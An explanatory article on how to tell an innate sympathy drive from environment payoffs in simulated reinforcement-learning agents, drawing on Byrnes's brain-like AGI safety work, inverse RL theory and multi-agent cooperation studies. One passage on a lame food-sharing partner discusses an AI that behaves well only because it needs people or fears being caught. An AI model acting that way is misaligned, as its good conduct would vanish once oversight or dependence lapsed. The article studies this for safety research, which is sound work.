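# Telling innate social drives apart from environment payoffs in simulated agents

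## What does it mean to test a social instinct in a simulation?

To test a social instinct in a simulation, researchers program a proposed social motive, such as discomfort at another's distress, into an artificial agent, let the agent learn in a small simulated world, and observe how it treats the other agents there. The method comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. Some researchers run these tests to understand human kindness, while others hope to build artificial intelligence that has something like it. The results are hard to interpret because, in a simulated world, even a purely selfish agent can easily benefit from helping others.

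### Reinforcement learning in one small example

A simulated forager lives in a corridor of three cells, with a den at one end, a berry bush at the other and an empty cell between them. The state is the cell the agent occupies. At each tick, the agent acts by moving, staying or eating. The rules of the world then produce the next state, and a reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what happened. In this example, each move gives a reward of −1 and eating the berries gives 10. The episode ends when the agent eats or at the twentieth tick, and the program then puts the agent back in the den for another try. The standard formal version of this setup is the Markov decision process, which *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) uses for a set of safety benchmarks. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that maps a state and an action to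 the next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

The agent has to collect as much reward as it can over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one tick away is multiplied by γ, a reward two ticks away by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, walking to the bush and eating is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, while staying in the den is worth 0. With γ = 0.3, the same walk is worth −1 − 0.3 + 0.09 × 10 = −0.4, so the agent does best to stay in the den and never eat.

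The agent begins by acting more or less at random. The learning algorithm then makes an action more likely in a given state if it has led to more reward than the alternatives. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. In all but very small worlds, the policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, so researchers can't simply read it. After training, they often freeze the policy, so that reward no longer changes it, and measure what the agent does.

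### Drive, payoff and habit

Suppose we add a second, hungry forager to the corridor, and the first one leaves it some berries. This is prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever its cause. There are three possible explanations for why the first forager helped.

One possibility is that the agent has an innate drive, a term the designer wrote into the reward function before any learning began. This term lowers the agent's reward while its neighbour is hungry, and the drive weight w sets how strongly it counts relative to the agent's own gains and losses. Learning can change how the agent responds to the drive but cannot remove it.

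An environment payoff can also produce social behaviour. This payoff is whatever the agent gains or loses through the world's rules, apart from the drive under test. For example, if a fed neighbour keeps predators away from the den, an agent with no social term in its reward function would also learn to leave berries for the neighbour.

Or the agent may be acting from a learned habit. Reward of either kind shaped its policy earlier, and the policy persists even though the reward is gone.

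In *Social drives 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies neuroscience, makes similar distinctions for the brain. He uses "reward" only for a signal inside the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the resulting signal, not the cheese. An innate drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that causes such signals. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and has come to seem good in itself. Byrnes argues that desires last only while they keep predicting reward, because the brain never stops learning and soon drops the ones that fail. A simulated agent with a frozen policy no longer learns, so its habits can persist indefinitely after their causes are gone.

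Hunger is also an innate drive, and food is valuable to a simulated agent only because a designer chose to reward eating. The distinction between drive and payoff is therefore made for the experiment, to separate the one social reward term being tested from everything else the agent can gain.

### Byrnes's proposal

Much of the interest in such experiments comes from a theory that Byrnes has been developing since about 2019. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem (the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas) learns from scratch within a lifetime. Genes specify how the Steering Subsystem (chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem) works. It supplies something like the reward function of reinforcement learning, made up of dozens of innate drives, some of them social.

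Social instincts matter to AI safety because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. Someone may one day build an AGI that learns roughly as the brain does, and its programmers will have to decide what to reward. In *Intro to brain like AGI safety 12 two paths forward* (2022), Byrnes says he thinks a kind upbringing would not be enough. People come to care about others partly because of drives they are born with, so he wants to describe those drives exactly enough to program them. In the last post of the series, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, he gives this research programme five stars. Its goal is to find the input-output functions of the circuits behind human social instincts, and to explain how learning builds our social and moral thinking on top of them.

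The main obstacle is what Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, calls the symbol grounding problem. A child's brain learns its concepts from scratch, so genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of neurons will stand for "my friend is sad". Yet that pattern has to trigger the right innate reaction. Byrnes proposes a possible solution, a "compassion / spite circuit" that works in four steps.

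1. Crude innate detectors for faces, voices, gait and the like raise a flag that means "thinking of a conspecific", that is, of another member of the species. A learned predictor comes to raise the same flag when the other person is absent and merely in mind.
2. The flag briefly cuts attention to one's own bodily feelings. A predictor that has learned, from one's own case, what pleasure and displeasure are like now responds to the feelings that the thought of the other person brings up. For a fraction of a second, its output is an estimate of how that person seems to feel.
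3. A "friend or enemy" setting fixes the sign. A friend's displeasure feels bad, and an enemy's displeasure feels good.
4. Physiological arousal scales the result, so that the mood of one's boss counts for more than the mood of an equally likeable neighbour.

Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams. Put as arithmetic it comes to roughly this:

social reward = flag × importance × friend-or-enemy × how the other seems to feel

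The flag is 0 or 1, while the friend-or-enemy setting and the other person's apparent feeling each range from negative to positive. In his 2025 post, Byrnes calls the result "Sympathy Reward" when the other person is a friend who is not thinking about you. When the friend is thinking about you, the same circuit produces "Approval Reward", the pleasure of being liked.

A programmer who wanted to give this drive to a forager in a corridor would need a value for each of the four quantities and a weight for the drive. Most of these values are easy to supply, since the simulator already stores the neighbour's hunger as a number that the programmer can feed straight into the reward function. Such an agent can show how a sympathy drive affects behaviour, but not whether a brain, or a brain-like AGI, could obtain the number in the way Byrnes describes, which is the harder half of his theory. The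 weight also needs care. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes reasons that a vanishingly weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, while an arbitrarily strong one would make a powerful AI maximise pleasant feelings at the expense of everything else that people value. He expects a useful range in between but does not know where it lies.

A drive can work as designed without leading an agent to help. Sympathy Reward makes another's suffering unpleasant, and Byrnes points out that the simplest remedy is to look away and think of something else. He finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend, and explains it with other drives, including Approval Reward. An agent whose reward depends on the hunger it can see might likewise learn to turn away. A researcher who counted only gifts of food would then wrongly conclude that the drive had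 no effect.

Byrnes describes the division into two subsystems as rock-solid in his own mind, but the particular social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises the proposal, but it is still changing, and a third version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), came out in May.

The evidence that a given social motive is innate in people is indirect. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes gives three reasons to think the wish to be liked and admired is innate. Small children crave admiration even where it brings them no visible advantage. Adults would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks well of them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do far more for them. And the wish varies a great deal between people, and is nearly absent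 in some psychopaths, whereas practically everyone learns a useful trick like scratching an itch with a fingernail. These reasons are sensible but not decisive. Learned strategies vary between people too, and a child's craving for admiration may well have brought rewards that its parents did not notice. Nobody can raise the same child twice, once with the drive and once without it, but a researcher can run a simulated agent both ways by changing one number.

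### The aintelope project

In 2022 three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg took up Byrnes's research programme and set out to test social instincts in simulated agents. They announced the project in *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"*. By then they had a toy world, a simple learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts. They planned to start with food and move on to social cues that would lead to collaborative behaviour, and they hoped to show that a few instincts are enough to shape prosocial behaviour. Ideally, they wrote, the agents would "show behavior consistent with having values like altruism or honesty".

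"Consistent with" is a weak standard, since a selfish agent in a suitable world also meets it. The team does not seem to have got far enough for this to matter. Its first status report, *aintelope project update* (2024), covers a year and a half of mostly volunteer work on a simulated savanna, agents with several instincts, and the code base, but reports no experimental results on a social instinct. The team does not appear to have published a later test of one. The founder, Gunnar Zarncke, has since turned to other work. Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* lists his 2026 project as a method for detecting agents inside complex systems without assuming where they are.

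The most substantial publication from the project's circle is the benchmark suite by Pihlakas, who joined aintelope in 2023 and drew on code from several of its members. One of its worlds, "Food Sharing", has two agents and a single food tile that never runs out. Only one agent can eat at a time, and an agent earns a cooperation score whenever the other one eats. This is a reasonable way to test whether agents can learn to take turns. But if the score were also the training reward, the world would be useless as a test of sympathy, because agents would be rewarded for letting each other eat whether or not they had a social drive.

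Pihlakas found that when layouts changed from episode to episode, agents trained with three standard algorithms, for about a million steps each, averaged between −82 and −90 on the combined score for food, movement and cooperation. An agent that moved at random averaged −87, and a set of handwritten rules averaged 41.5. We can't infer anything about the motives of agents that have learned so little, whatever their designers put into the reward function.

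### Two agents that share food

The confound can arise in a world hardly bigger than the corridor. Two foragers live side by side, and one has a spare meal. The giver loses 3 units of reward by handing it over. Once fed, the partner can join a hunt on the next tick, which brings the giver 6, worth 5.4 at a discount factor of 0.9. A selfish giver, with no social drive, gains 5.4 − 3 = 2.4 by sharing, so it learns to share. A sympathetic giver, whose drive adds 5 when the partner's hunger ends, gains 7.4 and also learns to share.

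If an agent with a sympathy drive and an agent without one share the same number of meals, counting meals can't distinguish them. The sympathetic agent would have shared without the drive, so its sharing is not evidence that the drive had any effect. The same problem arises generally because many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

Then the partner goes lame and can no longer hunt. Sharing still brings the sympathetic giver 5 − 3 = 2, and it carries on. The selfish giver now loses 3 with every meal it hands over, and it stops as soon as it has learned what a lame partner is worth. (If the researcher froze its policy before it ever met a lame partner, it may go on sharing from habit, and look sympathetic for as long as anyone cares to watch.)

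This is the case that matters for AI safety. An AI system that treats people well because it needs them, or because they might catch it misbehaving, has the motives of the selfish giver, and a sufficiently capable system may stop needing people. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes presents a debate between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist. The pessimist suspects that much human decency depends on a slim chance of being caught and would disappear under an extreme imbalance of power. Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives survive such an imbalance, but only if the system that produces them has the right set-up. A further question is whether training in a world full of shared hunts could give lasting concern for others to an agent that began with none.

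The lame partner tests Byrnes's own circuit less cleanly than it tests the simple drive in the example. Byrnes suggests that the friend-or-enemy setting may depend partly on who has brought one good things, such as food when one is hungry. If so, a partner's usefulness affects how much sympathy it receives. A partner that no longer helps with the hunt might no longer count as a "friend", and an agent with a faithful copy of the circuit could then stop sharing too, even though its reward for a friend's relief never depended on the next hunt. An experimenter can hold the setting fixed at "friend" to test sympathy alone, or let it change to test something closer to the human version, in which payoff and drive are already mixed.

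## Why can cooperative behaviour not show which reward produced it?

A single inequality covers the forager with the spare meal. Handing over the meal costs the helper c and gives the partner a benefit b. It may also bring the helper a later return R, counted after discounting for delay. The drive weight w converts the partner's benefit into reward for the helper. If keeping the meal is worth 0, an agent that has learned its world well helps when

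w·b + R − c > 0

For the two foragers, c was 3, R was 5.4 and the sympathetic giver's w·b was 5. When the partner went lame, R fell to 0. The inequality and the algebra of thresholds and slopes that follows from it are our own illustration, not taken from the literature.

### Three worlds

If b is 4, the partner's benefit is worth 2 to a sympathetic agent (w = 0.5) and nothing to a selfish one (w = 0).

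| World | Selfish agent, w = 0 | Sympathetic agent, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1, R = 2 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, helps | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, helps |
| c = 1, R = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, does not help | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, helps |
| c = 3, R = 0 | 0 + 0 − 3 = −3, does not help | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, does not help |

Both agents help when helping brings a return of 2, but only the sympathetic agent helps without that return. If the cost of helping then rises to 3, neither agent helps. The sympathetic agent's drive still cuts its loss from helping from 3 to 1, but the agent behaves as if it had no drive.

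The drive changes behaviour only when the cost lies between R and R + w·b, a range 2 units wide here. With a drive weight of 0.05, the range would be 0.2 units wide, and an experimenter who tried costs of 1, 2 and 3 would miss it. The return doesn't have to be zero for the two agents to behave differently. With R = 2, they differ at any cost between 2 and 4.

### Varying the stakes

A researcher can learn more by raising the cost until the agent stops helping. The highest cost it accepts is

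c* = R + w·b

If the researcher repeats the procedure with R fixed at 2 and benefits of 2, 4 and 6, the sympathetic agent stops at costs of 3, 4 and 5. The selfish agent stops at 2 each time because it gives the partner's benefit no weight. On a graph of c* against b, each agent's points form a straight line. The slope is the drive weight, 0.5 for the sympathetic agent and 0 for the selfish one, and both lines meet the vertical axis at the return, 2. Two values of b are enough to draw the line, and a third gives some check that it is straight.

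This breaks down if the return grows with the partner's benefit. A better-fed partner may hunt better, so that R = R0 + k·b, where R0 is the fixed part of the return and k is what the helper gets back per unit of benefit. Then

c* = R0 + (w + k)·b

and the slope is w + k. With R0 = 2 and k = 0.5, a selfish agent stops at 3, 4 and 5, exactly like the sympathetic agent before it. An agent with w = 0.25 in a world with k = 0.25 gives the same three numbers. More values of b only add points to the same line. To separate the two quantities, the researcher has to change k while leaving w alone, or measure k separately, for instance from the slope of a selfish baseline trained in the same world.

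### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning studies the general problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it partly to copy skilled behaviour and partly to identify the reward function that a natural system optimises. Their main obstacle was "degeneracy", meaning that the same observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

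Some members of this set are absurd. If every action earns the same reward, then every policy is optimal, including one that shares meals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give another example, a reward function that assigns a positive reward to whatever action the agent takes in each state and zero to every other action. Under this function, the forager is rewarded for the act of sharing, and for every other action it takes. Ng and Russell's heuristic is to choose the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This is sensible for copying a skill, but it gives no reason to think that the chosen reward is the one the agent has.

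The designer of a simulated agent wrote its reward function, but still has to find out which part of it the behaviour depends on. Watching the agent isn't enough, because different rewards can produce the same cooperative behaviour.

An agent's behaviour reveals more about its rewards if it sometimes takes the worse option. Much of the recent theory deals with entropy-regularised agents, which earn a small bonus for keeping their choices random. They take every action with some probability but take better actions more often, and a number λ sets how much randomness they prefer. For a choice between helping and not helping, the odds of helping are e^((w·b + R − c)/λ) to 1. In the first of the three worlds, with λ = 1, the selfish agent would help about 73% of the time and the sympathetic one about 95%, so counting meals would tell these two apart. However, a selfish agent with a return of 4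 would also help about 95% of the time. We can work out the sum w·b + R − c from how often an agent helps, but not how much each term contributes.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Choose any function v that gives each state a value, meaning how much reward the agent can expect from there on. Exactly one reward function then makes the observed policy optimal and v correct:

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) − γ·E[v(s′)] + v(s)

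Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The observer can measure π but is free to choose v. An observer who assumes that a fed partner will benefit the agent later will infer that sharing brings little immediate reward, and so will describe a return path. If the observer instead assumes that a fed partner has no future use, they will infer that sharing is rewarding in itself, which is an innate drive. Watching the agent for longer in the same world cannot show which inference is right.

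Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With three states and three actions in each, the reward function has nine numbers. The policy gives only six independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves three of the reward function's numbers undetermined, one for each state.

This limit remains in richer simulations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from small tables of states to very general state and action spaces. It also remains when agents respond to each other, since *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that a player's exact reward can be impossible to recover from one fixed pair of policies.

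### Potential-based shaping

The free choice of v has an older counterpart in a technique for speeding up learning. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, and these extras can accidentally change what the best policy is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds the following to the reward for each move from state s to state s′:

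F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The result is potential-based reward shaping. It changes the reward function, often drastically, but leaves the optimal policy as it was.

A designer could use this method to write a reward that looks much like sympathy. Let the potential be 10 when the partner is fed and 0 when it is hungry, with γ = 0.9. The agent gets 9 when the partner's hunger ends, loses 1 for every tick the partner stays fed, and loses 10 when the partner becomes hungry again. If the agent shares a meal and the partner is hungry again one tick after eating, the discounted shaping terms sum to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If the partner stays fed for one tick longer, they sum to 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. If it never gets hungry again, the discounted losses sum to 9, so the total is again 0.

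Once the agent has fully learned its world, it keeps its meal when its partner is lame, just as the selfish giver does. Anyone reading its reward function would expect it to help, because it receives 9 units for feeding a hungry partner. Yet its effective drive weight in the helping inequality is zero.

If an episode ends while the partner is still fed, the agent keeps its 9-unit bonus, which gives it a reason to help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines the potential as zero in terminal states, so the agent loses the bonus on its last move.

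Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change to rewards that is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every world. The sympathetic giver's drive is not a shaping term, because it added 5 whenever the partner's hunger ended and subtracted nothing when it returned. It can therefore change behaviour, perhaps in ways the designer didn't want. Giving a meal reduces the giver's reward by 3, so the giver nets 2 each time it relieves the partner and does better with a partner that keeps getting hungry than with one that is fed for good.

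### What a second world adds

Skalse and colleagues point out that there is no need to choose among the reward functions compatible with the data if they all lead to the same result in a given application. But these reward functions can give different predictions about behaviour under new conditions, such as how an agent will treat a partner that has stopped being useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this problem alongside its counterpart in economics and give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but it implies that the agent will carry on exactly as before when only the consequences of its actions change. The agent would be predicted to share with a lame partner as often as with one that can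 hunt, whatever its real motives.

Observing an agent under changed conditions narrows down which reward functions could explain its behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that if two entropy-regularised agents have the same reward function but face sufficiently different worlds, or discount the future at sufficiently different rates, their policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the agents' choices.

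The discount rate is easy to change in a simulation, and changing it can make the slope argument work. Suppose the drive rewards the helper at once, while the partner's hunting returns h per unit of benefit on the next tick. Then k = γ·h, and the slope is w + γ·h. The researcher trains the agent once with γ = 0.9 and once with γ = 0.3, and finds slopes of 0.65 and 0.35. The difference, 0.30, equals 0.6·h, so h is 0.5 and the drive weight w is 0.2.

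This works only because the two rewards arrive at different times. If the partner also takes a tick to digest the meal, and the drive responds only then, the slope is γ·(w + h). Slopes of 0.63 and 0.21, for example, would then both give w + h = 0.7, and the researcher still could not separate w from h.

The theorem therefore depends heavily on the worlds being "sufficiently different". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first world and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one, the two worlds together still cannot rule out the false one. Changing b while the return rises in step with it fails in much the same way, because one wrong explanation fits every setting.

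An experimenter should therefore choose environments for how they differ, since running many similar ones is mostly wasted effort. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their algorithm first picks environments that rule out different candidate rewards, then asks for feedback within them. With the same amount of feedback, it learned rewards that led to better behaviour in new environments than rewards learned by choosing queries uniformly. Their proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which fairly describes a designer's reward function that includes a weighted drive.

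### Caring about the outcome or the gesture

Cao and colleagues let reward depend on the state and the action. A sympathy drive may also depend on what happens next, which creates a further ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Behaviour depends only on an action's average reward over its possible outcomes, so shifting reward from one outcome to another does not change behaviour if the average stays the same.

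Suppose a thief takes half of all shared meals and the rest reach the partner. One agent has a drive that gives it a reward of 5 when the partner eats. Another gets 2.5 for handing over a meal, whatever happens to it afterwards. Both expect 2.5 from sharing, which is more than the 2 they lose by giving up the meal, so both share even though they get nothing back from the partner. If the thief starts taking every meal, the first agent stops sharing because it no longer expects any reward, while the second still gets 2.5 and keeps sharing.

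Skalse and colleagues prove that for noisily rational agents in a given world, the policy leaves only potential shaping and this kind of redistribution undetermined. They also show that if the world changes and an action's possible consequences have new probabilities, redistribution allows a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly to assign that action any average reward. An agent that always takes the best action reveals still less, because it never visits many of the states it could reach, and its behaviour there remains almost entirely undetermined. If a researcher has never observed a forager with a lame partner, the forager's record of sharing reveals very little about what it would do for one.

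### Where the formula misleads

The theorems and the helping inequality assume an agent that has found the best policy for its reward, or a noisy version of that policy. Skalse and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their results, since real demonstrators are rarely optimal or noisy in exactly the assumed way. Simulated agents often don't meet the assumption either.

Some agents are undertrained. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, is sure to reach the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An agent that has shared only twice, and whose partner caught nothing afterwards, cannot estimate R accurately. It may refuse to share even where, by the inequality, it should. Undertraining can also cause the opposite error. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*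 that an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly as if it had started with the potentials as its first estimates. The false sympathy described earlier is therefore equivalent to an initial estimate that a fed partner is worth 10. Experience gradually corrects this estimate, but a researcher who stops training early may well see the agent share and mistake the shaping for a working drive.

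Habit can also hide which reward produced the behaviour. Suppose a selfish agent learned to share when c = 1 and R = 2, and its frozen policy keeps it sharing after the return is removed (R = 0). Applying the inequality to the new environment would give 4·w > 1, and so a drive weight above 0.25, although the agent's actual drive weight is zero.

An agent may also be unable to see that the cost has changed. If the cost varies between 1 and 5 across episodes, with an average of 3, and the agent does not observe it, the agent can learn only the average. With w = 0.5, b = 4 and R = 2, it accepts a cost of up to 4, so it helps every time, even when the true cost is 5, and looks more generous than it is. With R = 0, it accepts a cost of up to 2, so it never helps, even when the true cost is 1. The researcher will not find the threshold that the formula predicts in either case.

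Economists face this difficulty when they study people, whose beliefs they cannot look up. Rawat and Rust explain that researchers commonly make the strong assumption that people's beliefs about the world are correct. When researchers know the reward, they can sometimes infer beliefs from behaviour instead. In professional tennis, the reward is fairly obvious because the server wants to win the game, so researchers have used where players serve to infer what they believe about their chances. The designer of a simulated agent also knows the reward. If the agent refuses to help at a cost well below R + w·b, the designer can suspect its training or its senses before blaming the drive.

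Finally, the inequality allows the agent only to help or do nothing, but Byrnes points out that a sympathetic agent can also look away. Suppose looking away relieves the agent's discomfort as fully as helping does, at a small cost a. Helping is then worth w·b + R − c, and looking away is worth w·b − a. The drive term w·b cancels, so the agent prefers helping only when c is less than R + a. For example, consider an agent with a drive weight of 0.5, a partner benefit of 4 and no return. Under the original formula, it helps when c is below 2. If it can look away at a cost of 0.5, it helps only when c is below 0.5, even if the drive is made ten times stronger.

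## How does an environment make selfish agents cooperate?

In the helping inequality, R is whatever the helper later gets back. Designers seldom set R directly. It follows from the rules about food, danger, partners and scoring, and sometimes from a rule the designer added for another reason, such as making the world more lifelike. Benefits can return to the helper in several ways, even leaving aside accidents of the program, such as how episodes end or whether agents share network weights.

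### Gathering and Wolfpack

Most early models of cooperation were tables of payoffs. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect (take the selfish option) get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

At the AI company DeepMind, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replaced the single choice with worlds in which cooperating or defecting takes a long series of moves that agents have to learn. To classify such a world, they pit cooperative and defecting policies against each other and enter the average scores in a table like the one above. The world is a sequential social dilemma if the scores meet four conditions:

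- Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- Mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- Mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- Either exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it (greed), or mutual defection beats being exploited (fear).

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a set delay. An agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent for a set time but earn no direct reward. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or removals were long, and less where apples were plentiful or removals were short. None of the agents had a social drive, so a researcher who tested a sympathy drive in a world full of apples could find peaceful agents with or without it.

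In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, with a bonus if both are there. The bonus represents two wolves' better chance of defending the carcass against scavengers. With larger bonuses and wider radii, both wolves were present at more captures. A wider radius can also raise this number without any change in behaviour, since it includes wolves that merely happen to be nearby. Sometimes the wolves met first and hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other, which looks considerate but also earns the waiting wolf the bonus.

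Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviors are harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Cooperation may therefore change because the agent's abilities change, even if its reward and the world's rules stay the same.

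### Tasks that need two agents

Wolfpack rewards wolves for hunting together but also lets a wolf hunt alone. Other environments require two agents, for example because a crate is too heavy for one to move or a door has two distant switches. A selfish agent then works with its partner because it cannot get the reward otherwise. Designers can easily add this requirement by mistake, since a task for two seems the obvious way to give agents a chance to cooperate. To check whether the requirement is causing the cooperation, a designer can let one agent do the job alone for the same reward. A selfish agent then has no reason to wait for its partner, but a sympathetic one may still wait if its partner gains from taking part.

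Selfish agents don't always learn to cooperate, even when cooperating would earn them more. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran a stag hunt with four agents on an 8 × 8 grid. An agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point, while a stag brings 10 shared points but takes at least two hunters. Agents using a standard algorithm, each learning from its own reward, settled for hares. A selfish baseline that fails to cooperate is therefore only weak evidence that the environment doesn't reward cooperation.

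### One score for the whole group

Researchers who want an effective team often give every agent the group's score. *s³* (2026), a method for training groups of language models, uses this formula:

team reward = S·(1 − 0.25·min(1, tokens used / tokens allowed))

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and tokens are the pieces of words that the agents write. A team that succeeds using half its token allowance gets 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent can raise this reward by sending a useful hint to a partner who then solves the problem. Helping a second partner reach the same answer uses more tokens without raising S. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains every agent on one collective result, with no individual credit, and its agents learn roles and a hierarchy that their designers did not set in advance.

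Under team reward, each agent is rewarded with the sum of everyone's payoffs, so helping raises its reward whenever b is greater than c. An agent with a drive weight of 1 and no return would behave the same way, but we would not call it selfish. Team reward can get into an experiment through a default setting, or because a researcher trains agents on a number meant only for evaluating them, such as the cooperation score in Pihlakas's Food Sharing world. Researchers can avoid this by giving each agent only its own payoff.

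*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) offers a standard test in which each of twenty worlds can run with private rewards, with the partner's payoff added at a set weight, or with one shared reward. Pant and Yu calculate the percentage drop in return from the weighted reward to the private one. The median drop was 59.7% in worlds about collective action and 24.2% in worlds about trust. This figure can overstate the change in behaviour, because the weighted return includes part of the partner's payoff. If an agent earns 6 and its partner 8, adding half the partner's payoff raises the agent's return from 6 to 10. The formula then gives a 40% drop, even if both agents act as before.

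Pant and Yu also describe "implicit cooperation" among agents that learn independently, in worlds where one might expect them to leave the work to others. But each agent's reward included its partner's payoff, so these agents were not selfish in the sense meant here.

A group score also doesn't show which agents bear the burden. In Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if some agents keep a river clean, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes a group that split into eaters and cleaners, which the group's total return doesn't distinguish. Among learners of one type, which had access to the other agents' true rewards, the poorest agent ended up with nothing.

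### Partners who remember

Suppose two agents can each give up c to give the other b, with b greater than c. A selfish agent gets nothing back for helping if they meet only once, but if they meet repeatedly, each can make its help depend on what the other did before. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the conditions under which selfish learners keep cooperating.

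One strategy, Grim Trigger, helps until the partner refuses and then never helps again. Refusing saves c now but loses all later help, so cooperation is stable if

γ > c/b

Another strategy, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, helps after a round in which both agents did the same and refuses after a round in which they differed. It can forgive a partner after one bad round, so the threat is weaker and the agents must care more about the future:

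γ > c/(b − c)

With b = 4 and c = 1, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.33. Reputation can replace personal memory. If agents help only partners with a good record, and see a partner's record with probability q, the first condition becomes γ·q > c/b.

A designer can make reciprocity possible by letting the same agents meet repeatedly and recognise each other, or by giving them a memory of earlier rounds. Reciprocity can't develop if strangers meet only once and have no records of each other. Lowering the discount factor γ should also weaken it, but less patient agents aren't always less cooperative. In Gathering and Wolfpack, agents with a lower γ defected less. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival only benefits an agent later.

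Geng and colleagues also found cooperation that came from neither a social drive nor a payoff. In single meetings, learners that started with optimistic estimates of cooperation's payoff and explored too little kept cooperating, although defection was the better choice. With b = 4 and c = 1, this can happen if they choose at random less than half the time, but more exploration stops it.

Selfish agents can learn to influence each other without a designer writing the strategy. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple strategies chosen at random, and had to work out from the play what kind of opponent it faced. Across 10 random seeds, the learners came to cooperate.

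To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained the stages separately. Agents that met many kinds of opponent learned to adapt to each within a game. A new agent could then exploit an adaptive opponent by pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two agents trained for such extortion met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Learners that played only other learners ended up defecting, and so did learners that knew from the start whom they faced. Cooperation here depended on what the agents knew about each other, and it came from mutual extortion rather than sympathy.

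### Training with random social preferences

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) used social drives in training to produce reciprocity that continued after the drives were removed. In each training episode, the program divides the agents into random groups and gives each agent a random share in its group's rewards. An agent sees only a noisy estimate of these shares, and some agents get more noise than others. An agent that is unsure whether another is on its side has to judge the other by its actions.

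Baker tested the agents without the reward sharing or the noise. In his prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, and each training game had a one-in-ten chance of ending after every round. Agents trained only on their own payoffs defected. Those trained with random preferences cooperated with each other, and defected more often against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity never appeared when groups shared rewards equally and there was no uncertainty.

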